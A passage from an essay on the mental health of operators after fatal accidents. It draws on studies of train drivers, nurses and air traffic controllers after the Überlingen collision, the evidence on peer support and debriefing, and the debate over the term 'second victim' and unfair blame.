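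Studies of train drivers are more useful for separating distress from fault, because a driver can rarely do anything when someone jumps in front of the train. In *Railway suicide*, Richard Farmer and colleagues (1992) interviewed London Underground drivers a month after such incidents and found that 16.3 percent had post-traumatic stress disorder and 39.5 percent had other conditions, such as depression or phobias. So people can develop these conditions even when they are blameless, although some of these drivers may have recovered soon afterwards.

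Air traffic controllers sometimes get help from trained colleagues. *Critical Incident Stress Management in Aviation* (2006), edited by Jörg Leonhardt and Joachim Vogt, describes this support, including its use after Überlingen. Such accounts show how the support works, but we need trials to find out whether it helps. In a trial on 12 Royal Navy warships, Neil Greenberg and colleagues (2010) found that a peer-support programme made no significant difference to sailors' mental health, though few of the sailors went through a traumatic event during the trial. Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002) reviewed other trials and found that a single debriefing session soon after a trauma didn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder and might make it more likely. Employers should therefore offer help without forcing anyone to relive the accident in a debriefing soon afterwards.

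None of these studies followed people who supervise automated cars or AI systems. Among the Austrian nurses, the closest cases are perhaps the three whose symptoms followed an event involving a medical device. Train drivers, like supervisors of automation, have little time to prevent a death. But drivers usually know that nobody could have stopped the train, while a supervisor may wonder for years whether she could have reacted in time.

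Some people who have lost relatives to medical errors object to the term "second victim". Melissa Clarkson and colleagues (2019), in *Abandon the term "second victim"*, argue that the term presents harm to patients as bad luck and helps health workers and hospitals avoid responsibility. Van Gerven, Seys and colleagues, in *Trauma for physicians and nurses after an adverse patient event*, call the patient and family the "first and most important victim", which answers only part of this objection. A careless operator can suffer terribly and still owe the family an apology, and calling her a victim may make that easier to forget. "Distressed staff" would be a plainer term that leaves open whether anyone was at fault.

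### Why "it wasn't your fault" may not be enough

The German investigators were not assigning blame, but Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* presented their findings as blame. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* called Skyguide the most widely criticised party. At the 2007 trial, some defendants blamed the controller, who had since died and could not answer them, for not following procedures.

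Unfair blame can hurt the bereaved too. An official in Bashkortostan, the Russian republic that most of the dead children came from, complained that in the first days after the collision the Swiss had accused the Tupolev's pilots of incompetence. Switzerland's transport minister admitted that Skyguide had issued misleading information, according to Swissinfo.

An operator who already feels guilty may find it hard to reject unfair blame, especially since hindsight bias can make the danger seem obvious to her too. Her colleagues may avoid her just when she most needs to talk to someone who knows the job. The harm done by the blame itself is hard to measure, because the operators who are blamed most have often been in the worst accidents.

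It would have been only partly true to tell the Zurich controller that the collision wasn't his fault. It would be true for most of the train drivers, but they were still driving the train. This reassurance may also sound like something people say to be kind. The port operator would have more reason to believe a colleague who told her that 40 other operators had faced the same four seconds in a simulator and none had stopped the carrier in time. She might still want to visit the mechanic in hospital, and it would be a mistake to talk her out of it by repeating that she had done nothing wrong.
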